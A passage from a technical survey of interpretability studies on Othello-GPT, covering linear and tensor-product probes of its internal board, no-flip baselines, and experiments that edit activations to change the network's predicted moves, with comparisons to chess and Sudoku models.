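A network with four blocks and one head per block responded to edits much like the full-sized one. The one-block networks did not respond, and Hazineh and colleagues conclude that they encode the board linearly without using it. That conclusion seems too strong, because a probe after the only block reads the vector just before the unembedding, when no heads or neurons are left to act on an edited board. The block's neurons could already have used information about the discs that its heads had just gathered. If so, the edits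 came too late to affect that use, which would also explain why edits after the last block of a deep network fail.

### How far a probe could get without flips

A high accuracy is only impressive if simpler information could not produce it. Garg measured how much of the board one can predict from the move list without ever turning over a disc. He trained ordinary classifiers on three summaries of the moves, each containing the one before:

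- the square in question and the number of moves played;
- also, whether either player used the square in the last four moves, which player it was, and how far the square is from the latest move;
- also, whether anybody has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago.

The fullest summary is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. In the running example, after C5 and C4, that board shows the wrong colour only on D4 and D5.

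Garg treats the accuracy of these classifiers as a floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board completely. A probe's score then becomes the share of the distance between floor and ceiling that it covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

A probe that matches the floor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Garg tested everything on the same 1,000 random games, taking eight positions from each and splitting the data by game.

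| What the baseline knows | Floor | *U*, linear, absolute | *U*, nonlinear, absolute | *U*, linear, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 66% | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc | 80–81% | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white was right on 74% of squares, a lower accuracy than that of a classifier that labels each disc by who placed it and ignores flips. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the same kind of baseline and perfect accuracy, so the activations must encode the effects of flips linearly. A nonlinear probe with the relative labels scored 98.5%, so adding a hidden layer did not improve accuracy.

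Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than earlier studies used, and describes the resulting scores, including the nonlinear probe's 45%, as lower bounds. The probe for black and white reached 89% on this data, while that of Li and colleagues had reached 98.3%. The same formula with a floor of 80% converts their figure to roughly 91%, close to the result for the relative labels, though the comparison is rough because the floor might also rise with more training data. Much of the gap between the encodings therefore reflects how many examples a probe needs. A nonlinear probe has to learn the product *mp* separately for every square. The relative labels remove that step, so a few thousand positions are enough.

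The baselines show the same effect on a smaller scale. The fullest summary records who placed each disc relative to the player about to move. From this summary, a linear classifier predicted mine and theirs with 80% accuracy, close to the 81% of the best nonlinear classifier. The gap was wider for black and white, where the linear classifier reached 76% and the best nonlinear one 80%.

Garg's no-flip baseline does not include shortcuts that approximate flips. A classifier might learn, for example, that discs next to the latest move have often just been flipped. Garg notes that a baseline with such heuristics would score higher, leaving less of the probe's accuracy to attribute to the network. The baseline also helps estimate how much a single block contributes. After block 0, the relative probe of Hazineh and colleagues was right on 90.8% of squares, about halfway from the no-flip baseline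 to a perfect board. The two studies tested different games, so this is an estimate, but it suggests that the first block already accounts for many flips and that later blocks handle the harder cases.

### Linear in which labels

Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the 2022 results. Both groups found that linear probes cannot read black and white from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly reports that the board is linear only if the squares are coded as mine or yours. If changing the labels can create linearity, it is less clear what kind of fact linearity is.

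Wattenberg contributed an analogy to the 2023 paper. Imagine a network with a perfect model of the physical world, in which researchers find a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. They could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, because they have to take a square root to get the distance. But Newton's law of gravity,

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

uses the square of the distance. For a network that computes gravitational force, $r^2$ may be the more natural quantity, and the neuron represents it linearly. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder, and warn researchers against projecting their own preconceptions onto a network. Black and white are what a person sees on an Othello board, and the first probes used them for that reason.

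The labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" come from the rules of Othello, and the same definitions apply to every square. If labels could be chosen arbitrarily, the claim of linearity would be trivial, because one could draw a random plane through the activations, name its two sides, and say that the network represents the named property linearly.

The labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" also suit the task. A move is legal if the new disc would be next to a run of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own, whichever colour the player has. Nanda notes that swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. A neuron that detects an opposing disc on D2 and the mover's own on E3 can therefore work for both players. If the network stored colours, it would need one neuron for black on D2 and white on E3 and another for the reverse, and each would also have to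 depend on whose turn it was.

The analogy also leaves out a difference that does not depend on the observer. If ownership is a direction in the residual stream, a neuron in the next block can respond to it directly but would need an extra step of computation to respond to colour. Likewise, both descriptions of the neuron in the gravity example are correct, but a neuron in the next layer could use $r^2$ directly and would need further computation to get $r$.

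The harder problem for research on other networks is that a failed linear probe proves little. The network may lack the feature, store it nonlinearly, or store a closely related feature linearly, and Li and colleagues could not tell from their error rates which was true. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can always reply that researchers have not yet found the right labels, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. That reply would be weak here if researchers had tried dozens of labellings until one worked, but a neuron's activity suggested the labels before Nanda trained any probe, and the first attempt succeeded.

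## How the square directions share a common structure

A full set of linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" has 192 directions in the residual stream, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. A list of these directions does not show that C4 lies below B4, or that an opponent's disc on C4 is in the same state as one on H8. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) suspect that the linear representation hypothesis is too simple to be a complete account. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, by Andrew Lee with Wattenberg and Viégas, tests whether the relative directions that Nanda and colleagues found break down into shared parts, with one vector for each square and one for each state.

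### Binding a state to a square

The method comes from the tensor product representation, which Smolensky (1990) defined in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* as a way for a network to store which value belongs to which variable. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain the need for it with the sequence 2, 1, 7. A network that only added up a vector for each number could not tell this sequence from 2, 7, 1. It could use a separate vector for every combination of number and position, but then the vectors for a 2 in first place and a 2 in third place would have nothing in common. A tensor product representation has one vector for each number and one for each position. It multiplies each number's vector by the vector for its position and adds up the products.

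On an Othello board, the squares take the place of the positions and the states take the place of the numbers. If $r_s$ is the vector for square *s*, $f_c$ the vector for state *c*, and $y(s)$ the state of square *s*, the whole board is the matrix

$$B=\sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. To read a square, one computes the score $r_s^{\top}Bf_c$ for each of the three states and picks the highest-scoring state.

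Take only D4 and D5 in the running position, where Black is to move, D4 is "theirs" and D5 is "mine". Let the square vectors be (1, 0) for D4 and (0, 1) for D5, and the state vectors (1, 1) for mine, (1, −1) for theirs and (−1, 0) for empty. Then

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

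Multiplying by the vector for D4 selects the first row, (1, −1), which is the vector for "theirs". The scores are 2 for theirs, 0 for mine and −1 for empty.

If the square vectors overlap, with D5 now assigned (0.6, 0.8), reading D4 gives (1.6, −0.4). This is the vector for "theirs" plus 0.6 times the vector for "mine", and the second term comes from D5. The scores are 2 for theirs, 1.2 for mine and −1.6 for empty, so the answer is still right, but by a smaller margin. Zhang and McCoy point out that an exact reading is possible whenever the square vectors are linearly independent. Here, multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0) removes D5's contribution. With more squares than dimensions, the vectors can't all be independent, so some interference between squares is unavoidable.

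### The factorised probe

Lee and colleagues start from the residual stream *x* and train a linear map *M* that turns its 512 numbers into a matrix, $B=M(x)$. They train the square and state vectors at the same time, so that the scores $r_s^{\top}Bf_c$ predict the board. In a variant of the probe, each square has no vector of its own and instead combines a vector for its row with one for its column:

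$$\text{score}(i,j,c)=\langle T,\;u_i\otimes v_j\otimes f_c\rangle,\qquad T=M(x),$$

where *T* is a three-dimensional table of numbers, $u_i$ the vector for row *i* and $v_j$ the vector for column *j*.

For any given square and state, the score is still a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. The probe therefore can't compute anything that an ordinary linear probe couldn't. Writing out the product for 52-dimensional square vectors and 2-dimensional state vectors shows how it is more restricted:

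$$w_{s,c}=\sum_{a=1}^{52}\sum_{b=1}^{2} r_{s,a}\,f_{c,b}\,m_{ab}.$$

Each of the 192 directions $w_{s,c}$ is a weighted sum of the same 104 vectors $m_{ab}$. Each weight must be the product of two numbers, one that depends only on the square and one that depends only on the state.

With these dimensions, the probe reached 99% accuracy late in the network, as the linear probes did. Cao and colleagues refitted it on 20,000 games and measured 99.20% accuracy after block 5, compared with 99.37% for linear probes. The state vectors need at least two dimensions because, in one dimension, the three scores for a square are fixed multiples of a single number. The state with the middle multiple can then never have the highest score.

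The factorised probe has 56,582 parameters and the linear probes have 98,304, but much of this saving comes from redundancy in the linear probes rather than from shared structure. Adding the same amount to all three scores of a square leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two directions per square can produce the same probabilities as three. Linear probes without this redundancy would need 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the factorised probe is only about 14% smaller than that.

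Lee and colleagues also tested whether compressing the linear probes would work as well as the factorised probe. They used truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation to a table of weights using a limited number of independent directions. With 80 directions, the compressed probe had about as many parameters as the factorised probe but was only 85% accurate. It needed 120 directions, and 1.5 times the parameters, to reach 99%. They conclude that the factorised probe captures more than a low-rank approximation. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to SVD. The factorised probe has 104 shared directions for about the same number of parameters, and these could be adjusted to predict the board, whereas SVD only keeps the weights as close as possible to the originals. A low-rank linear probe trained on the board labels would be a better comparison.

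### Recovering the linear probes

The formula for $w_{s,c}$ turns a trained factorised probe back into 192 ordinary directions. Lee and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare these with linear probes they had trained separately. With 64-dimensional square vectors, the match was almost perfect for every square and state. With 56 dimensions, it was weaker but still close.

The match at 64 dimensions was inevitable because each square can have its own dimension. Each square's vector then picks out one row of *B*, and the two numbers in that row can serve as a separate probe for that square. Lee and colleagues describe the 64-dimensional probe as a reparameterisation of the linear ones. The same applies to the row-and-column variant with eight dimensions for rows and eight for columns, which has a separate slot for each of the 64 squares. Its row vectors were nearly orthogonal, as one would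 expect if each row had its own dimension. Its high accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network treats rows and columns separately.

With fewer than 64 dimensions, the squares have to share dimensions. The two probes still match at 56 dimensions, which shows that the linear directions work quite well under this constraint. The match is partly expected, since both probes learned to predict the same labels from the same activations.

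### Neighbouring squares have similar vectors

The compressed probe has only 52 dimensions, so its 64 square vectors must overlap, and the pattern of overlap resembles the board. Lee and colleagues plotted the vectors in three dimensions with Isomap, a method designed to preserve distances measured along chains of near neighbours. The points formed a saddle-shaped surface, with rows A to H in order along one curve and columns 1 to 8 along another.

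Li and colleagues made similar plots in 2022 from the weights of their probes for black, white and empty. They took one weight vector per square, used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the vectors along the directions in which they varied most, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The trained networks produced a recognisable grid, but the untrained network also produced one, though it was somewhat jumbled. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

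The rules of Othello create such correlations. A new disc must touch an opposing one, and play spreads outward from the centre, so a disc on one square makes discs on the surrounding squares more likely. A probe for C4 can therefore become more accurate by using traces of moves to nearby squares. Its weights will then resemble those of the probes for neighbouring squares, even if the network has computed nothing about the board. A grid in the probe weights may therefore come from correlations in the games rather than from the network's computation.

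Lee and colleagues used two baselines to separate these sources. For the first, they replaced Othello-GPT's activations with a random code. They assigned a random vector to each combination of square and state, and summed the 64 vectors for a board to get its code. The boards still came from real games, but the code contained no geometry. For the second, they trained the probe on boards whose squares they had filled independently at random, which also removed the correlations.

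They then grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they were, and measured how well these distances explained the variation in cosine similarity between square vectors. The distances explained 54% of the variation for Othello-GPT, 24% for the random code and 3% for the random boards. So correlations in the games account for some of the geometry, but Othello-GPT's activations add a good deal more. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector also belonged to squares that touch it on the board, compared with about 11% if squares were picked at random. The baselines' nearest neighbours included many more unrelated squares.

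### The shape of the state vectors

PCA on the three state vectors gave two axes, one separating empty from occupied squares and the other separating "mine" from "theirs". When Lee and colleagues plotted the matrix *B* for a sample position, the 64 squares also fell into three clusters arranged like the state vectors. The four centre squares were outliers, presumably because they are never empty, so the probe has no examples of "empty" to learn from there.

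It is tempting to read these axes as the network's own concepts, but the layout of the state vectors is partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrices *P* and *Q*,

$$r_s^{\top}Bf_c=(Pr_s)^{\top}\,\big(P^{-\top}BQ^{-1}\big)\,(Qf_c),$$

so one can stretch or shear the square and state vectors as one likes and let *M* absorb the change. Every prediction stays the same. One can also add the same vector to all three state vectors, because this only shifts a square's three scores together. Between them, these freedoms allow the triangle formed by the three states to take any shape, including one in which "mine" is the odd one out. Cao and colleagues saw this in practice: the angle between state vectors changed from 131.3° to 104.5° between two random seeds, while accuracy stayed the same.

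The analysis therefore used differences between scores, which do not depend on the choice of vectors. One difference compares mine with theirs, and the other compares the average of those two with empty. The analysis applied both to 1,000 positions in which a move flipped exactly one disc, and compared the result with that of another legal move by the same player that left the disc alone. The two readings of that square differed by about 14 logits on average, which is a large gap, since a difference of 5 already means odds of about 150 to 1. The distinction between mine and theirs therefore holds regardless of the triangle's shape.

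The same freedom affects the square vectors, and therefore the saddle and the similarity figures. A different but equally accurate probe could have a different layout. The 54% figure thus depends on both the activations and the probe's training procedure, and repeating the measurement with several seeds would show how stable it is. This freedom does not explain why Othello-GPT scored higher than the baselines, since all three probes were trained the same way.

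### Whether the factorisation belongs to the network

High accuracy cannot settle this question, because the probe also reached 99% on the random code. In that code, the vector for "theirs" on D4 is unrelated to the vector for "theirs" on D5 or for "mine" on D4, so there was no factorisation to discover. The probe succeeded anyway because 192 random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can send each one to any chosen vector. *M* can therefore send each one to the matching product $r_sf_c^{\top}$, in which case the structure comes entirely from the probe.

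The geometry is better evidence about the network, since the random code produced much less of it. But Othello-GPT's activations also encode information that the random code leaves out, such as the latest move and the legal replies, which depends on which squares are close together or in line. This information could make the vectors of nearby squares more alike even if the network has no separate vector for each square. Edits through the factorised probe change the predicted moves as intended, but so do edits through ordinary linear probes, so this result does not favour either description.

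Lee and colleagues show that the linear directions can be factorised, but they do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and states.

A more demanding test would try to reconstruct the activations from square and state vectors. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, did this for recurrent networks trained to read a sequence of digits and repeat it. They replaced the vector produced by the first half of the network with a sum of products of digit and position vectors, and left the second half unchanged. For a network that read from left to right, over 99% of the outputs were correct when the position vectors encoded the distance from both ends of the sequence, but only 11% when they encoded the distance from the end alone. None of the six schemes they tried worked well for a network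 that read in both directions. This method can therefore reject a proposed structure, which the accuracy of the factorised probe on Othello-GPT cannot do.

Zhang and McCoy also withheld some combinations during fitting. Their approximations still worked for these combinations, as expected if the parts are shared. For Othello-GPT, one could withhold every position with an opponent's disc on D4, fit the square and state vectors on the rest, and check whether they predict the activations for the withheld positions. The prediction should fail if the network's 192 directions are unrelated.

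Even a successful test would support only the parts that researchers looked for. Squares also may not be the natural unit in every game. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found that linear probes on a Sudoku-solving transformer perfectly recovered which digits each row, column and box contained, but identified the digit in a given cell only about 80% of the time.

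## Editing the internal board to change the predicted moves

Several groups have edited the board inside Othello-GPT to test whether the network uses it to predict moves.

### A worked edit and two ways to score it

In the running example, changing D4 from "theirs" to "mine" removes D3 from Black's legal moves and adds B4 and F4. The legal moves are then B3, B4, C3, E3, F3 and F4.

In the null intervention, the unedited network still predicts the five moves that are legal on the real board. Scored against the edited board, it makes three errors, because it wrongly predicts D3 and misses B4 and F4. A successful edit should reduce the errors to zero.

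Li and colleagues counted errors slightly differently. They took the network's *N* highest-scoring moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and added the number of illegal moves on this list to the number of legal moves missing from it. In the example, *N* is 6, so the unedited network's list contains the five moves that are legal on the original board and whichever other move ranks sixth. That makes two errors if the sixth move is B4 or F4, and four otherwise. The count is always even because each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one.

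This score depends only on the ranking, so it would be perfect even if B4 and F4 received far less probability than the other four moves. Baldwin reports that after Nanda's first edits, newly legal moves received much less probability than moves that had been legal all along. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the predictions and an even distribution over the legal moves, and found the same trends as with the error count.

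### Gradient descent on the activations

Li and colleagues made their edits with nonlinear probes, which don't supply a fixed direction for each state of a square. They used gradient descent instead, in four steps:

1. Run the network on the move list up to a chosen block, and take the residual stream *x* at the last move.
2. Give *x* to the probe and compute the cross-entropy loss between its output and the desired board *B′*.
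3. Change *x* a little in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeat:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}.$$

4. Run the next block on the changed vector, edit that block's output in the same way, and continue to the last block.

The edit lowers the same loss used to train the probe, but it changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed. The parameter α sets the size of each step.

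The probes used the absolute encoding, so the edit to D4 would change it from white to black. The success of such edits is consistent with the later finding that the network stores ownership rather than colour. Colour is ownership multiplied by *p* (*c* = *mp*), where *p* is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, so the derivative of colour with respect to ownership is *p*. A gradient through a good colour probe can therefore push ownership in the correct direction for either player, which a single fixed colour vector cannot do.

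The best results came from starting after block 3 and editing the output of each of the last five blocks. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't:

| Boards | Null intervention | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means that at most 60 of the 1,000 cases contained any error, and 0.06 means at most 30. The unreachable boards, like the one in the worked example, are the more informative test because no training game contains them.

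### Why the next block can undo an edit

In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after block 4, but the probe on block 5's output showed the original colour again. The new colour persisted only when they repeated the edit in later blocks.

The edit changes only the vector at the last move. The vectors at earlier moves still encode the real game, and attention heads in the next block can copy from them. The edited vector also keeps traces of the real game that the probe does not detect. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that the network shows the "Hydra effect", in which later components compensate for a change to earlier ones.

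Edits that start too early or too late also fail. In the first blocks, the internal board is not yet reliable, so an edit there disturbs a calculation still under way. In the last blocks, an edit changes what the probe reads but comes too late to change the moves, as in the tests by Hazineh and colleagues. The late failures are evidence that the edits don't work by raising and lowering the scores of moves directly. If they did, they should work well just before the unembedding, which computes those scores.

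Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested which blocks of the network need access to the earlier moves. They trained their own copy, with a loss of 2.03 nats per move, and then stopped the attention heads from accessing earlier positions from a given block onward. Cutting off blocks 6 and 7 raised the loss by 0.013 nats, and cutting off block 5 as well raised it by 0.076. Starting the cutoff at block 4 or earlier raised it by more than 0.25. The network has therefore gathered most of the information it needs from earlier positions by the end of block 4.

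An edit at about that depth should need no repetition, since later heads bring in little that could reverse it and there are still blocks left to use the new board. Brodjian and colleagues found that it does work. They flipped one disc after 20 moves in each of 1,000 games, editing a single layer through a linear probe. They scored the result on the squares whose legality the flip changes, with

$$\text{Edit Index}=\frac{d_{\text{old}}-d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}+d_{\text{new}}},$$

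where $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the distances from the network's predictions to the correct ones for the real and the edited board. The index was −0.93 without an edit and +0.82 with one, which puts the predictions about ten times closer to the edited board than to the real one. The single-layer edit worked best after block 3 and failed from the end of block 5 onward.

Li and colleagues had thought that editing one layer was unlikely to be effective. The later result shows that one layer can be enough if it is the right one, although the single edit removed only 70% of the null intervention's error over the whole set of moves.

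### Adding a vector to flip or erase a disc

Once Nanda had found that the board is linear in the relative encoding, gradient descent was no longer necessary. Nanda and colleagues simply added the linear probe's direction *w* for the desired state of the square, scaled by a factor α, at every layer:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,w_{s,c}.$$

To change D4 to "mine", one adds the direction for "mine" on D4. They repeated the test on 1,000 cases with the same scoring, and added a second test in which they erased a disc by adding the direction for "empty":

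| Edit | Null intervention | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods work about equally well for flips. The result for erasures is remarkable because an occupied square never becomes empty in Othello, so the network had no examples of this change to learn from. The edits also still worked in the second half of the game.

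Nanda and colleagues also found directions for whether the latest move flipped a given disc. They subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour, so that the predictions should fit a board on which the disc had kept its old colour. In the running position, White's move to C4 has just flipped D4, and undoing that flip gives the same target board as the worked edit. The average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network makes some use of these directions, but changing them is less effective than changing the square's state.

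If the states of different squares are separate directions, one should be able to edit several squares by adding their vectors. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports such composed edits on 1,000 held-out positions, with both linear and factorised probes. For the factorised probe, Lee and colleagues replaced the product of the square's vector and its old state vector with the product for the new state,

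$$\Delta B=r_s\,(f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})^{\top},$$

and used a pseudoinverse to translate this change back into the residual stream. They edited every layer at the last move and counted any move with a probability above 1% as predicted, so that newly legal moves needed more than a high rank. Error counts were close to zero for both kinds of probe, even with several edits at once.

### Replacing the whole board and changing the turn

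Baldwin tested the limits of such edits on the copy trained on 5 million games. In one example, adding vectors after block 3 alone flipped two discs at once, and the model assigned almost all the probability to moves that were legal on the new board. Such edits could also place a disc on an empty square that nobody had played.

Baldwin then replaced the entire residual stream at the last move with 512 numbers, computed from a desired board using the pseudoinverse of the probe's matrix. This also overwrote any information that the board probes don't measure. In about 28,000 trials, Baldwin gave the network the moves of one game and wrote in the board from another. The network put the least probability on illegal moves when the replacement came after block 3 or 4. Replacements in earlier layers mostly reverted to the real board, and those in later layers lacked information that the network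 needed for choosing moves. The best layers for editing the board were therefore earlier than the best layer for reading it, since the probes were most accurate after block 5.

Brodjian and colleagues made similar edits with a small network trained to turn a board into a residual stream vector. Overwriting the model's vector with the network's output after block 4 gave an Edit Index of +0.81. They also wrote in the network's vector for the current board, which should change nothing if the board captures everything that matters. The predictions stayed accurate only when they did this after block 3 or 4. Memorised activations can't explain the result, since averaging the vectors of the ten training positions with the most similar boards never produced a successful edit.

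Baldwin also edited the turn. Adding the direction for "Black to play" after block 0 left the board unchanged at first, but the following blocks computed a new board in which most discs had swapped owners. In one example, the network predicted the other player's moves almost perfectly, but it also gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. These two errors matched mistakes in the recomputed board. The edit worked poorly in the first few moves of a game and more consistently later.

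Baldwin had less success after training a network on games in which each player chose the available move closest to a favourite corner 80% of the time. A probe identified the favourite corner with 99% accuracy, but adding the probe's direction never fully reversed the preference. The edit immediately disturbed the internal board, and later blocks repaired it. Probes on the network trained on games without such preferences had already reached 93%, presumably because a player who favours a corner has more discs near it. The "corner" direction may therefore have mostly encoded information about the discs.

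### Similar edits in chess

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested vector edits on a 12-block transformer trained on 94 million online chess games. They subtracted the probe's direction for the piece on the square that the network favoured as its next token, as if removing the piece from the board. They then measured the probability the network gave to legal moves.

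Without an edit, 99.7% of the model's predictions were legal on the real board, but only 41.0% would still be legal without the piece targeted by the edit. The edit raised the second figure to 88.8%. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features without using labels, left it at about 41%.

Edits using random vectors of the same length left the network's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits. The probe edits therefore changed the prediction because of their direction rather than their size.

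But this is a weaker test of an internal board than the one in Othello. The network gives its top move about 60% of the probability on average, and almost all the rest goes to other legal moves. An edit that only suppressed the top square as an output would shift probability to those moves and score well without changing the internal board. In the Othello example, an edit to D4 has to make two other squares, B4 and F4, likely.

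Davis and colleagues also describe a case that avoids this problem. After the opening moves e2e4 and d7d5, the network gave 75.8% to White's pawn on e4 capturing the black pawn on d5. They then moved two black pawns in the internal board, one from d5 to d7 and one from e7 to e5, which left the white pawn with nothing to capture and no room to advance. After this edit, the network gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2 and almost nothing to moving the pawn on e4, although the edit had not touched e4. One would expect this kind of indirect effect from a board, but this is a single example.

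### Latent saliency maps

Edits can also show which discs a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues did this with latent saliency maps, which they compute as follows:

1. Choose a predicted move and record its probability, $p_0$.
2. Edit the state of one square *s*, and record the new probability of the same move, $p_s$.
3. Give the square the score $S_s=p_0-p_s$.
4. Repeat for every square and colour the board according to the scores.

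In the synthetic model's maps, the high scores fell almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal. The championship model's maps were more complex.

The running position shows both how the method works and where it fails. Suppose that the network predicts perfectly, with equal probability for every legal move, and that each edit flips exactly one disc. The scores for D3 and E3 would then be:

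| Flipped disc | Black's legal moves afterwards | Score for D3 | Score for E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | C3, D3, E3, F3, F4 | 0 | 0 |
| C5 | B3, B5, C3, D3, E3, F3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| D4 | B3, B4, C3, E3, F3, F4 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| D5 | C3, E3 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| E4 | B3, B4, C3, D3, E3 | 0 | 0 |
| E5 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3, F5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The move D3 flanks D4 against D5, and these two discs have by far the highest scores in its map. E3 is legal along two lines, through E4 to E5 and through D4 to C5. Flipping any one of these four discs breaks at most one line, so the move stays legal, and none of the four has a score above 0.03. Li and colleagues point out that single edits can show that a line needs all of its discs (the AND in the rule for legal moves) but not that any one line is enough (the OR).

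The small scores of 0.03 arise because the edit increases the number of legal moves from five to six, so each gets a smaller share of the probability. They don't reflect whether the move is legal. Similarly, flipping D5 leaves only two legal moves, which raises the probability of E3 from 20% to 50%. D5 therefore gets a score of −0.30 for E3, although it plays no part in making E3 legal. Using the move's logit (its value before the softmax function) would avoid much of this problem.

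The maps also miss discs in long lines. Li and colleagues find that when a move flanks several opposing discs in a row, only the first scores highly. Changing the second disc to the mover's colour makes it the far end of the line, so the move still flanks the first disc.

Editing squares in pairs would reveal both lines that make E3 legal, because flipping D4 and E4 together makes the move illegal. A board has 2,016 pairs of squares, which is manageable for a network of this size, but moves that are legal along three or more lines would need larger combinations. Li and colleagues left this problem to future work.

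### Side effects and the strength of an edit

For an edit to test one square, it should leave the others alone. Adding the direction for state *c* on square *s* changes the linear probe's score for any other square *s′* by

$$\alpha\,w_{s',c'}\cdot w_{s,c},$$

which is zero only if the two directions are orthogonal. Probe directions for neighbouring squares often overlap. When Baldwin flipped A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves in that position, the probes also read B2 as black, and the network gave a low probability to B4, which should have stayed legal.

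Baldwin could not tell whether the network's representations of the two squares overlap or whether the probe for A1 had learned to rely on B2. In either case, the prediction was wrong for the intended board but right for the board decoded with the probes after the edit. The side effect therefore makes the edit less precise, but it is not evidence against a causal role for the board.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent side effects by adding a penalty for changes to other squares, but it didn't clearly help. In one setting, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 across nine penalty weights. Brodjian and colleagues used a pseudoinverse to find the smallest change to the activations that produces the desired probe scores on every square at once. This removes side effects on the linear probe's readings, though the network may still use the same activations in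 ways that the probe doesn't detect.

Researchers must also choose the strength of the edit, since one that is too weak has no effect. In the chess network, Davis and colleagues scaled each edit to half the size of the normalised residual stream, and found that edits more than ten times as strong produced nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength should fall exponentially as the move list grows.

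Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths for each edited square in every test case, or 100 combinations when two squares were edited. If their near-zero errors come from the best combination in each case, they show that a suitable strength exists, but not that it could be chosen without knowing the correct moves. This would make the success rate look better than it would be in practice, but it is unlikely to explain the effect. Brodjian and colleagues reached the same conclusions after choosing their settings on separate edits, and in chess, random vectors had little effect at a strength that worked for the right direction.

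In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection, that edits defined by a separately trained probe may not match the geometry the network uses for its predictions. Their alternative uses no probe and adjusts the activations directly to make a chosen output more likely and the original one less likely. That may be a better way to control a language model, but it could not test whether Othello-GPT represents a board, because it would make B4 more likely through any change that worked, whether or not the network represents D4. The probe edits are informative because the researchers fit the probes to boards, without using the moves that should follow from the edit.

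### Whether editing many layers is a fair test

If the network keeps restoring the real board and the researcher keeps overwriting it, the final prediction may reveal less about how the network normally works.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, address this doubt as part of a formal definition of a world model. They split a network into a first part that turns the input into an internal state *Z* and a second part that turns *Z* into the output. In a transformer, the natural choice for *Z* is the set of vectors at all positions after one block, because all later computation depends on them. The 2022 edits don't fit this scheme because they changed the vector at only one position, but did so after several blocks.

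Their first reply is that a researcher may edit just part of *Z*. Editing a single layer had some effect even in 2022, but the effect was weaker because the unedited positions passed information about the real game to later blocks. Their second reply is that each layer splits the network in its own way, so repeated edits are interventions on different splits. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper, where some layers are still writing parts of the board while others already use it. Controlling the board may therefore require changes in several places, even if one layer is enough to read it.

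This is a reasonable account of why repeated edits work better, but they are still not equivalent to a single edit. Repeated edits cannot show at which depth the board matters, or whether the network would keep an altered board without further edits. The single-layer edits by Baldwin and by Brodjian and colleagues are stronger evidence on both points, because the remaining blocks process the altered vector without further intervention.

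Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also distinguish a causally complete world model, which fully determines the output, from a merely causal one, which determines some aspect of it. Flipping single discs can only support the weaker claim, because the rest of the activation stays in place and may contribute to the prediction. Overwriting the whole activation vector comes closer to testing the stronger claim. After blocks 3 and 4, a vector computed from the board alone can largely replace the real one, although the predictions become somewhat less accurate.

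### When a readable board resists editing

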